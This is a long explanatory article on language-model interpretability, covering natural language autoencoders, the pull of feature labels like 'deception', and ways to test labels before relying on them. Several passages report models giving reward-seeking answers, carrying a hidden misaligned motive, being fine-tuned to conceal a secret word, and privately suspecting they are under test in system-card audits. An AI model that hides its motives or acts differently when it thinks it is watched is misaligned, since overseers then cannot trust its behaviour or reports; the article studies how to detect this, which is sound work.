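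Flow-NLA cut the share of unsupported claims by 8 to 17 percentage points with almost no change in how well the descriptions answered questions about the text. Scores for predicting the model's response fell by two to four points on two of the models and rose by about two on the third. Despite the improvement, the text still doesn't support most of the claims. The new reward doesn't check claims against the text either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still reward unsupported wording.

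### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem is more fundamental than invented details. They divide a description into a part that *identifies* the activation and a part that *characterises* what it does. Their example describes a state that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the rebuilder to find the right activation. The claim about softening bad news could then be false or missing without affecting the score.

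They contrast this with an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labeled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed it and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should have failed if the feature had played no part in the answer. Rebuilding an activation from its description doesn't test the description this way, because nobody changes the model and observes the effect.

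One of Anthropic's own tests seems to count against this argument. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, so true claims do appear to raise the score more. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated false claims. One would expect both results if claims raise the score by being close to the right subject, since true claims are usually the closest. The results were also noisy, and the deleted claims were all about the text, while the dispute is over claims about what the model was doing.

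Anthropic has stronger evidence from editing descriptions. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This increased how often Claude gave odd numbers, and by more than adding a random vector did. In a similar experiment with a rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description changed the planned rhyme about half the time.

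Šekrst and Geld accept that these descriptions pointed to something that affects the output, but they argue that the evidence for this came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. That seems right, and it fits with Anthropic's advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld also doubt that the reward experiment shows a "belief", because a state that merely represented the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way.

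The disagreement matters most for suspicions of being tested, where no one can check what the model believes. Anthropic made test prompts more realistic and steered the model toward or away from such suspicions, and the descriptions generally changed as expected. But a state that represents "this prompt looks artificial" would probably change in the same way. Šekrst and Geld want NLA reports to separate the identifying and characterising parts, give the error rate for checkable claims, and mark the rest as hypotheses until someone has tested them on the model.

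### Does the describer just restate the text?

A simpler objection applies to all methods of this kind. An activation contains a lot of information about the preceding text, so a describer could roughly reconstruct the text and summarise it. The summary might be accurate but contain only what a person could learn by reading the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs do this to some extent, as their descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. A describer can't copy a whole training text, because its output is under 500 tokens and the texts are longer. But the researchers also note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to track the NLAs' progress, so good results on those tasks don't answer the objection.

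The same concern applies to activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about an activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models give vague or invented answers, and that they are hard to evaluate because they may be restating the text. A describer might also add information stored in its own weights. Lek and colleagues cite this as a finding of *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), which used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly question-answering tasks. In Anthropic's hidden-motive test, the describer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so some of the motive it described may have come from its own weights. The description would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence about that activation.

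One way to meet the objection is to ask for information that isn't in the text, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did in their evaluations in *Activation Oracles*. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a particularly clear version of this test in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. For each of four open models, they used three copies fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow", depending on the copy) without ever saying it. They gave all three copies the same prompts, none of which contained any of the words, and applied the NLA made for the original model to the copies' activations.

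On the text that was identical for all three copies, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Restating the text can't explain this, because the descriptions named a different word for each copy when the text was the same. So the descriptions can carry information that is in the activations but not in the prompt, at least when that information is a single word the model has been trained to hide.

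### Describing the difference between two activations

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took this further by subtracting one activation from another and describing the result. If a describer's output really depends on the content of the activations, it should describe what is left after the subtraction.

They started with word analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". They subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman", and gave the result to the NLAs for the same four models. At the most informative position, the descriptions contained the target word ("queen") 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. The describer could have produced "queen" just by associating it with one of the added words. But even in analogies where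 the description of that added word alone never mentioned the target, descriptions of the combined activation contained it 77% to 82% of the time.

Next, they gave the same neutral prompt to an original model and a fine-tuned copy, and subtracted the original's activation from the copy's. With 20 secret words per model, the descriptions of these differences revealed the word for most copies, often at tokens before the user's message, so the word couldn't have come from the prompt. A few results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the describer mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whatever the secret word was.

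More training helped one of the two models much more than the other. They rewarded the NLA for naming the secret word on some of the copies, then tested it on other copies with different words. The share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

These are some of the best results for free-text descriptions, because the right answer was known in advance and the describer couldn't find it in the prompt. But naming a hidden word requires identifying what has changed, which doesn't test whether a sentence about the model's reasons or plans is correct.

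NLAs did less well when fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour broadly. The team used three copies of Qwen2.5-7B that had become generally misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. An AI agent read the descriptions and tried to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. NLAs averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles and 3.55 for a simpler method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80.

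Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked at the descriptions to see why. Nearly all of them opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the financial or medical subject only in passing, if at all. The agent mistook the repeated opening for the main finding. The describer learned to open this way in training, probably from Claude's summaries.

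## Why does a familiar word feel like an explanation?

Descriptions of a network's activations, whether one word or several sentences, are in ordinary English, and readers bring everything they know about those words to them. AI researchers had this problem long before anyone labeled features. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticized programmers who called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, or a data structure GOAL, and then assumed that the program understood things or had goals. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine explains in a summary of the paper that the names describe what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does.

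McDermott thought the programmer was the person most likely to be misled. According to the passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

*Truly Part of You*, an essay that discusses the same paper, gives another of his examples. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two symbols, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second symbol is renamed G1073, the statement becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which looks much less impressive. The program works exactly as before, because it never contained anything more than the link.

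### From "deception feature" to "feature 4,817"

The same test works on a feature. Suppose a researcher finds a feature whose 20 strongest examples all come from novels and all show a character lying. The feature stays at zero on 200 random passages, and steering with it makes the model write stories about liars. The researcher calls it the "deception feature". The table shows which predictions still have some support if the feature is renamed "feature 4,817".

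| Prediction | Evidence left after renaming |
|---|---|
| It will fire on a lie in another novel | The 20 strongest examples |
| Adding it will produce stories about liars | The steering test |
| It will fire when the model misleads a user | None |
| It will fire on a misleading statistic | None |
| It will stay silent on an honest mistake | Almost none, since random passages rarely contain one |
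| Removing it will make the model more honest | None |

The researcher expects the last four predictions to hold because the word "deception" covers novels, statistics and the model's own answers. They may all be true, but the labels "characters who lie" and "betrayal in fiction" would fit the same evidence and lead to different predictions. Anyone who wants to use the feature to catch a model lying needs the third prediction to be true, and nothing in the experiments supports it.

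Feature labels have one advantage over the names in McDermott's examples, which expressed the programmers' hopes. Whoever labels a feature has usually looked at some of the text that activates it. Chen's test with mismatched labels showed that the right labels contain real information, which would be lost if every feature were renamed. Renaming is more useful as a test of which predictions come from the evidence and which come only from the word.

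### A name suggests a cause

In Molière's comedy *Le Malade Imaginaire* (1673), a student doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to make people sleep. "The model lied because its deception feature fired" can explain almost as little, though it sounds as if it identifies the cause. If the only evidence for the label is that the feature fires on text about lies, the sentence adds little beyond the fact that something inside the model was active at the time.

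Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, measured how much a name adds to an explanation. Each of their three experiments had 160 participants, recruited online in the United States. One story was about Randy, who took a valuable painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly told him to. Half of the participants read that he did it because he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half read the same explanation with the tendency named "Depathapy", a word the researchers had invented, so it gave no further information about Randy. Participants then rated how satisfying the explanation was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

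The second experiment called the tendency a "condition", with or without the name, and the third stated that this condition causes the tendency.

| How the explanation described Randy | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| He has a tendency | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| He has a condition defined by a tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| He has a condition that causes a tendency | 4.08 | 3.74 as printed, probably 4.34 |

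The name made a significant difference in the first two experiments but not in the third. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people treat a name as a sign that the behaviour has an underlying cause. Once people have been told that there is a cause, the name adds no further information.

The last number in the table looks like a misprint, because it doesn't fit the paper's own statistics. The paper reports that unnamed explanations were significantly more satisfying in the third experiment than in the second, with *t* = 2.60. With 80 people in each group, a rise from 3.58 to 3.74 would give only about 0.55. A mean of 4.34 gives the reported value:

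$$t = \frac{4.34-3.58}{\sqrt{(1.86^2+1.84^2)/80}} \approx 2.60$$

where 1.86 and 1.84 are the standard deviations. The correction makes the paper's case stronger. Stating a cause then raised the unnamed explanation by 0.76 points, nearly as much as the name had in the second experiment, and the named version had no advantage left.

In the first experiment, people who saw the name also thought it more likely that others with the tendency would behave like Randy (5.31 versus 4.29) and agreed more strongly that the tendency had the same cause in everyone who had it (4.21 versus 3.73). A reader who makes the same inferences about a "deception feature" will expect it to fire on other kinds of deception and to be their only cause inside the model. Feature absorption and the "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5 are reasons to doubt both expectations.

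The experiment also shows a gap in McDermott's test. "Depathapy" meant nothing to the participants, yet it made the explanation more satisfying. Renaming a feature "feature 4,817" removes the associations of the word "deception", but the new label is still a name, and a reader may assume that it refers to a single thing with a single function.

All the stories were about odd human behaviour, loosely based on psychiatric syndromes, and people may be especially ready to assume that a disorder has one hidden cause. Giffin and colleagues suggest that the effect might not extend to other kinds of category, such as mathematical concepts. It isn't obvious whether a feature is more like a disorder or a mathematical concept. *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, a later paper by another team, replicated the result, but it used the same sort of story. It also reports that a label can keep affecting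 how people see a category after they have forgotten the label itself.

### Words that other people already use

A label can also seem more explanatory because other people use it. *Explaining without Information*, by Hemmatian and Sloman, summarises four experiments (published in full in 2018) on entrenchment, their term for how widely a community has adopted a label. People rated explanations that used an entrenched label as better, even when the label only named the thing it was supposed to explain. In the last two experiments, most participants couldn't report that entrenchment had affected their judgment.

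A follow-up study shows that a label can seem explanatory even when it contains almost no information. In *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020) wrote scenarios in which one psychiatrist asks why a patient has an unfounded fear of parasites, and a colleague answers, "Because he has perreptophobia." In one version, mental health experts already accept that name. In the other, the colleagues have just made it up. Both versions state that nothing else is known about perreptophobia. The 361 participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far the reply answered the question, and they gave the accepted name significantly higher ratings.

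Some of the 360 people in another experiment were told that the symptoms occurred together by accident and had no common cause. They still found the accepted name more explanatory, and the name made them more inclined to believe in a common cause.

The researchers also tested mental health professionals, who are a better comparison for AI researchers than the general public is. The professionals thought uninformative labels made bad explanations in general, but they still preferred the commonly used ones (p = 0.039). Their preference disappeared when the order of the scenarios made the experiment's purpose obvious, while laypeople's preference remained. So experts seem able to correct for the effect when they notice it. The study reports its main comparisons as p-values rather than average ratings, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was in either group.

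Molnar and Sloman report a similar result in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*. Supporters of US political parties rated a circular explanation as more informative when they thought a political community already used its label.

A feature label could become entrenched in a similar way. Suppose a language model labels a feature "deception", a public website displays the label, and several papers repeat it. Each repetition would entrench the label further, even though nobody had run another test. But the experiments varied only whether people used a new word, and "deception" was entrenched long before anyone attached it to a feature. The studies didn't test whether readers carry their acceptance of the word over to its new use.

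### Technical words and missing steps

Explanations of a model's behaviour also contain technical terms, which can make a poor explanation more satisfying. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. One circular explanation of why some candy gives off sparks when crushed was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A version with jargon added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

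Across three topics, adding jargon to circular explanations raised the average satisfaction rating by 0.68 points, from about 2.8. It did not change the ratings of complete explanations, which described each step between the cause and the effect. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also raised the ratings of circular explanations, so people can't have been learning anything from the terms. Cruz and Lombrozo found that people notice the gap in a circular explanation when it uses plain language, but assume that jargon fills the gap when it is present.

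"The model refused because its refusal feature fired" has the same structure. "Refusal" repeats what the sentence is meant to explain, and "feature" is the technical term. If the result carries over, a feature label will persuade people most when they know least about the steps between the input, the feature and the output. Someone who could describe those steps would gain little from the label.

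People are also poor at judging whether they could describe such steps. The standard demonstration is a set of experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil from 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they worked:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
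3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capital cities, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

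*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests one reason. "How does this work?" can mean how to operate a device or how its parts produce the result, and people who can answer the first, easier question may think they have also answered the second. Similarly, a researcher who knows that adding a "coffee" feature makes a model talk about coffee knows how to use the feature, but may not know which earlier computations activate it or what the later layers do with it.

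Cruz and Lombrozo found that making people explain something themselves also reduces the effect of jargon. After participants tried to write their own explanations, their satisfaction with circular explanations fell by 0.42 points if the explanations contained jargon and rose by 0.13 points if they did not. The equivalent for a feature would be to write down what happens between the input and the output without using the label. "It detects deception" would not count, and for most features people probably could not write anything more.

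### From volunteers to researchers

None of these experiments showed participants a feature label, and most participants were members of the public with no particular interest in the subject. Interpretability researchers know more, can look at the activating text, and have professional reasons to be suspicious, but expertise does not seem to be enough protection. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that other studies have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues for taking seriously the possibility that it affects scientific thinking, and Keil's *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) discusses the view that scientists may not differ much from laypeople in this respect. McDermott ended his paper by saying that people in other fields probably had equally bad faults.

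The naming experiments also differ from researchers' use of labels because they asked how satisfying or informative an explanation seemed, not whether it led people to make wrong predictions. A label might make researchers more confident and also improve their predictions, as Chen's results with language-model scorers would suggest. The danger is that confidence rises more than accuracy. To measure that, an experimenter could show three groups the same examples for a feature, giving one group its label, another its number and the third a wrong label. Each person would predict whether the feature fires on new inputs and state how sure they are. If the group given the feature's own label were more confident but no more accurate, the label would have done harm. If confidence and accuracy rose together, the worry would be much weaker.

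Cruz and Lombrozo cite a finding that merely expecting an algorithm to be able to provide an explanation makes people feel that they understand more. This may matter for feature labels, because language models write most of them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may overrate their understanding when they believe that the source of an answer knows more than it does. The model that wrote the label "deception" may have been given only 15 passages, but its label looks the same as one that a researcher spent a week checking.

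The experiments on invented words also leave out the effect of a word's existing meaning, which may be the strongest effect in practice. "Depathapy" and "perreptophobia" had no meaning of their own, so they could only suggest that a cause existed, whereas "deception" suggests what the cause is, when it operates and why it matters. Researchers who have the word in mind may also notice examples that fit it more readily than those that don't, as people did when they saw patterns in random sentences. The size of this extra effect is a guess, since these studies deliberately avoided familiar words.

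### In defence of early names

Scientists often have to name something before they understand it. Giffin and colleagues point out that even "dormitive virtue" was less silly than Molière made it sound, because the scholars he mocked used such terms for a power inside the object. On that reading, the student was claiming that something in the opium causes sleep. Chemists showed he was right when they isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century. The term correctly placed the cause in the opium, although it didn't describe the mechanism.

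A feature label can be useful in a similar way. Nobody can remember what features 4,817, 9,463 and 30,028 respond to, and researchers can't tell from a number what to try next. The label "deception" suggests testing the feature on misleading statistics, honest mistakes and the model's own lies. The label's predictions about these cases are the same unsupported ones that the renaming test exposed, but they also make the label worth having, because each could turn out to be false. McDermott objected to people treating such predictions as already established. He considered the programmer guilty only "until proven innocent", so a name could still be justified. A made-up word such as *sentiment<sub>M</sub>* avoids some unwanted associations, but it also suggests fewer experiments.

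Incomplete understanding isn't a sufficient objection either. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists can avoid fooling themselves by treating each one as provisional. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions before they see the results. A researcher who writes down in advance how a "deception" feature should behave will find it harder to stretch the word afterwards to cover whatever the feature does.

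Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people who are satisfied by words they don't understand need not be irrational, because they may be treating the words as placeholders for knowledge that somebody else has. Most people use "antibody" and "inflation" this way, and it usually works because specialists can say what the words mean and correct misuse. It works less well for a label that a language model wrote and nobody has checked, because there may be no specialist who knows more about the feature than the reader does.

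## How can a label be tested or repaired before anyone relies on it?

AI companies already use labeled features as evidence about the safety of their models. Anthropic did so in an April 2026 system card, the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. Labels used in this way need harder tests than an automatic score.

### Labels in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card's methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

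Anthropic used features like these to search transcripts from the model's training. *Section 4b*, a summary on the same website, describes an automated pipeline that flagged transcripts with activations in the 99th percentile, clustered them and filtered for worrying behaviour. This search relies on strong activations, where labels usually fit best, but it can miss a lie that does not activate the "deception" feature.

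According to Failure First, a commentary on the card, the main conclusion from these methods is that representations of rule violation, concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model did something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning gave no clear sign of this. The commentary also reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the methods found signs of the model privately considering that it was being tested. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports hidden awareness of evaluation in 7.6% of "interactions". The two figures may count different things. If an interaction is one turn of a conversation, and each turn has an independent 7.6% chance of showing such a sign, a transcript of four or five turns has about a 30% chance of showing at least one.

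Besides reading the labels, Anthropic used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered causally. This method estimates how much a small change in each feature would change the output. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also studied what happened when the model's representations of being tested were suppressed. Neither check shows that a label is right. For example, the "guilt and shame" feature fired on words like "dishonest", but a feature for the vocabulary of wrongdoing would also fire on them.

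A June 2026 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread mentions two practical problems with such audits. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern syntax or particular words unrelated to safety. Auditors therefore have to choose a few features to examine, probably partly by label.

### A feature for Arabic script

Some labels have passed much harder tests. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script in a language model with only one layer. They wrote a formula to decide whether a piece of text *s* counts as Arabic script:

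$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

The value is positive if the text is more likely in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. A computer can apply this to millions of tokens, because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. The team then made five separate checks:

1. *Does the feature fire only on Arabic script?* Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The share rises from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% above an activation of 5.
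2. *Does it fire on all Arabic script?* Not quite. The correlation between the feature and the formula was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. In a random sample, the feature missed five cases of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another Arabic feature fired instead.
3. *Does it have the expected effect?* Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The team also fixed the feature at its highest observed value to see how the model continued a list of numbers.
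4. *Is it just a neuron?* No. The neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of other languages.
5. *Does it appear in another model?* A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with it at 0.91.

The results also show that the feature fires on Farsi and Urdu, so "Arabic script" is a better label than "Arabic language". A more exact label would mention the gaps, but most uses wouldn't need that detail.

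### Curve detectors

An earlier project tested a family of ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves, each in a different orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, summarise the evidence as seven arguments:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Generate an image that activates the neuron as much as possible | The image shows curves |
| Look at photographs across the activation range | Strong activations are on curves, weaker ones on imperfect curves |
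| Draw artificial shapes | The neuron fires on curves near its orientation, but not strongly on straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotate a photograph that activates it | It gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts |
| Read the weights leading into it | They form an understandable procedure for detecting curves |
| See which later neurons use it | They detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes |
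| Set the weights by hand to detect curves | The new neurons behave much like the originals |

These tests are useful together because a label can pass one and fail another. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) points out that many of the photographs that most strongly activate one curve-detecting neuron show clocks. Someone who saw only those photographs might have labeled the neuron "clocks", but it also fires very strongly on a plain drawn curve.

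Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The images came from the whole activation range, and he used four groups: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for an estimated 55% of the neuron's total activation. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that much of the rest comes from labeling errors, because tracing what had activated the neuron often revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. That explanation favors the label, but the drawn shapes and the weights support the label independently.

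The work took months, although the team had expected a week. Olah and colleagues also accept that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else that nobody has found.

### Why "deception" is harder to test

Arabic script and curves have definitions that a computer can apply, so researchers can produce many clear examples, change one property at a time and count errors without relying on anyone's opinion. Bricken and colleagues say they picked their features because they were easy to analyse, and that even "text concerning fantasy games" would be difficult to define in this way.

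A deception label is even harder to test, because whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, which may not be clear from the text. Two careful people can disagree about whether an advertisement or a polite excuse is deceptive. If the feature doesn't activate on such a case, nobody can be certain whether the feature or the test is wrong. The test can be wrong even when the definition is simple. Bricken and colleagues studied a DNA feature that activated on sequences containing spaces or punctuation, which their own formula missed.

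Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* suggests testing a "deception" feature on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases. Researchers could also test the part of the concept that they can define. For example, they could tell a model to give the wrong capital of France and check whether the feature fires on the false answer but not on an honest mistake. If it does, that would support the narrower label "deliberately false answers to factual questions".

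### Is the label wrong, or the feature?

When a label fails, the wording may be poor, or the feature may have no pattern that any short wording could describe. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to tell these cases apart with four scores from 0 to 1:

- *Clarity*: a language model writes texts that fit the label. The score is high if they activate the feature much more strongly than random texts do.
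- *Responsiveness*: a model reads existing texts from different parts of the activation range and judges whether each contains the labeled concept. The score is high if those that do activate the feature more strongly.
- *Purity*: the same judgments, but the score falls if texts without the concept also produce strong activations.
- *Faithfulness*: the largest increase in the labeled concept that steering can produce in the model's output.

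Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If *p* is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept has the higher activation, the score is

$$|2p-1|$$

so 90% of pairs gives 0.8 and an even split gives 0. Ties should count as half, since SAE features are zero on most text.

One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the texts that activated the feature contained the word, but low on clarity because new sentences about belts didn't activate it. This combination suggests that the label needs rewording. Another feature fired strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words, which lowered both clarity and purity. Rewording is less likely to help there, although Puri and colleagues would accept a label that listed all of a feature's meanings.

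Better labeling raised three of the four scores. For a thousand features of a Gemma SAE, labels from Puri and colleagues had an average clarity of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the labels on Neuronpedia. Responsiveness rose from 0.67 to 0.78 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. The new labels had an advantage, because the team had used FADE to improve its prompts. Faithfulness stayed at 0.17, as one would expect if the new labels described the inputs better but not the effects. Labels that the team derived from the output scored higher on faithfulness and lower on clarity.

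*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of repaired labels. Neuronpedia's label for one feature described web development instructions, but texts written from that label didn't activate the feature at all. The new label named the programming language Dart, and texts written from it activated the feature strongly. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

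A label that is too narrow can still pass this test. If the Dart feature also fired on a second programming language, testing it on texts about Dart would not show this. The purity score might, because it uses the feature's own activating examples.

### What three experts found in 16,384 features

FADE relies on a language model's judgments. Kim and colleagues added human judgment with DECODE, a program that helps researchers sort features by what went wrong. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Three language models labeled each feature, and each label got three scores: detection, fuzzing and similarity in meaning to the passages that activated the feature. DECODE then showed researchers where the labels and scores agreed.

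Three experts each spent about two hours with the program. They inspected some features by hand, and a simple classifier learned from their decisions and sorted the rest. The table shows the results for each expert.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| No clear pattern in the examples | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Labels missed a pattern in spelling or form | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
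| Labels missed the topic or context | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If these figures are right, most bad labels in this dictionary come from bad features, and better prompts for the labeling model would fix only a small share of them.

The figures are much less certain than they look. Each expert assigned a final category to only about a hundred features by hand, and the classifier categorised the rest. To check the results, one author, helped by Claude Opus 4.8, recategorised 233 of the features. Measured against those categories, the experts' decisions had an average F1 across the five categories of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features were probably harder than usual, because the program directs experts to doubtful cases. The author's categories are also an opinion, as the paper acknowledges.

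Three language models with similar training can make the same mistake, so agreement between their labels doesn't prove the labels are right. That agreement can also influence the person checking. One expert read the suggested labels before the examples and later had to reverse three decisions. The other two looked for a pattern first and didn't have this problem. Some features marked "no clear pattern" may respond to several clear concepts, or to one that neither Kim and colleagues nor their experts had a word for.

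People inspecting features caught one error only by comparing two of them. One feature fired on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while the other fired on "state". Each label was reasonable on its own, but the "sta" feature seemed to skip "state".

### Judging a feature without a label

Researchers can also test the examples before anyone writes a label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a reader five short passages. Four activate the feature and one, the intruder, doesn't. If the reader can pick out the intruder, the others must have something recognisable in common, even if the reader can't put it into words. A reader who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

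Paulo and Belrose did this themselves for 105 features from a small language model and were right 64% of the time on average, or 78% when the examples came from the top tenth of the activation range. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83.

They also compared existing scores with their own performance. Fuzzing scores correlated with their performance at 0.77, but detection scores at only 0.48, although van der Ben and colleagues had found detection to be the most stable score. A score can therefore be repeatable without matching what people find interpretable.

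In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When four activated it very strongly and one very weakly, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. This suggests that for many features, the passages that activate them weakly differ in content from those that activate them strongly.

The test helps to decide what to repair. If readers can find the intruder but the label predicts activations badly, a better label probably exists. If readers can't find the intruder, rewording is unlikely to help. Success doesn't prove that the feature is a meaningful unit, though. The strongest examples for random directions in BERT also shared patterns, so random directions would make a useful comparison here too. The test also doesn't check silent cases, because the four matching passages always activate the feature.

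### Testing the label "medical advice"

Suppose a language model has labeled a feature "medical advice", and a company wants to use the feature to detect when a chatbot gives such advice. The researchers first define medical advice in writing as text that tells someone what to do about a health problem. They also fix the activation level that counts as firing, so that they can't change it later to make the label fit. The times below are rough guesses that allow about a minute to read each passage.

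| Step | Error it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top 20 passages from each of five corpora | A label that fits only one kind of text | 2 hours |
| Read 20 passages from each tenth of the activation range | Off-label cases, especially at weak activations | 3 hours |
| Write 50 varied inputs that fit the label | Silent cases | 2 hours |
| Write 100 inputs that almost fit, and draw 50 unrelated ones | A label that is too narrow or names the wrong property | 3 hours |
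| Score the feature with other features' labels | A good score that doesn't depend on the label | Computer time |
| Steer and remove the feature on new prompts | A label that describes inputs but not effects | 3 hours and 2,000 model answers |

The corpora should include chat transcripts, because the company will use the feature on chats. If the passages that activate the feature most strongly are all advice in a health forum but descriptions of drugs in an encyclopedia, that is an early sign that "advice" is the wrong label.

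For the second step, each tenth should contain the same number of activating passages. The average over all ten then estimates how often the label is right when the feature fires. The people judging the passages shouldn't see the activations.

The inputs that fit should include unusual ones, such as bad advice, advice in Spanish and a grandmother in a novel saying "Keep your foot up and skip the dance." Those that almost fit should have either the medicine or the advice, but not both. "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach" is medical but isn't advice, and "Keep your receipts for the tax office" is the reverse. Suppose the feature fires on these numbers of passages:

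| | Advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 45 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Not medical | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Comparing medical advice only with unrelated text would give the label a balanced accuracy of (0.90 + 0.98)/2 = 0.94. Comparing it with medical text that contains no advice gives (0.90 + 0.16)/2 = 0.53, barely better than guessing. The feature responds to medical text whether or not it gives advice. If the five silent cases all lack medical terms, "medical vocabulary" would be an even better label.

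Fifty passages are enough to expose an error this large, but a rare error could go unnoticed. Even if the feature had fired on all 50 examples of medical advice, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, because a feature that fails 6% of the time will fire on 50 examples in a row about one time in 20. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 passages without a failure.

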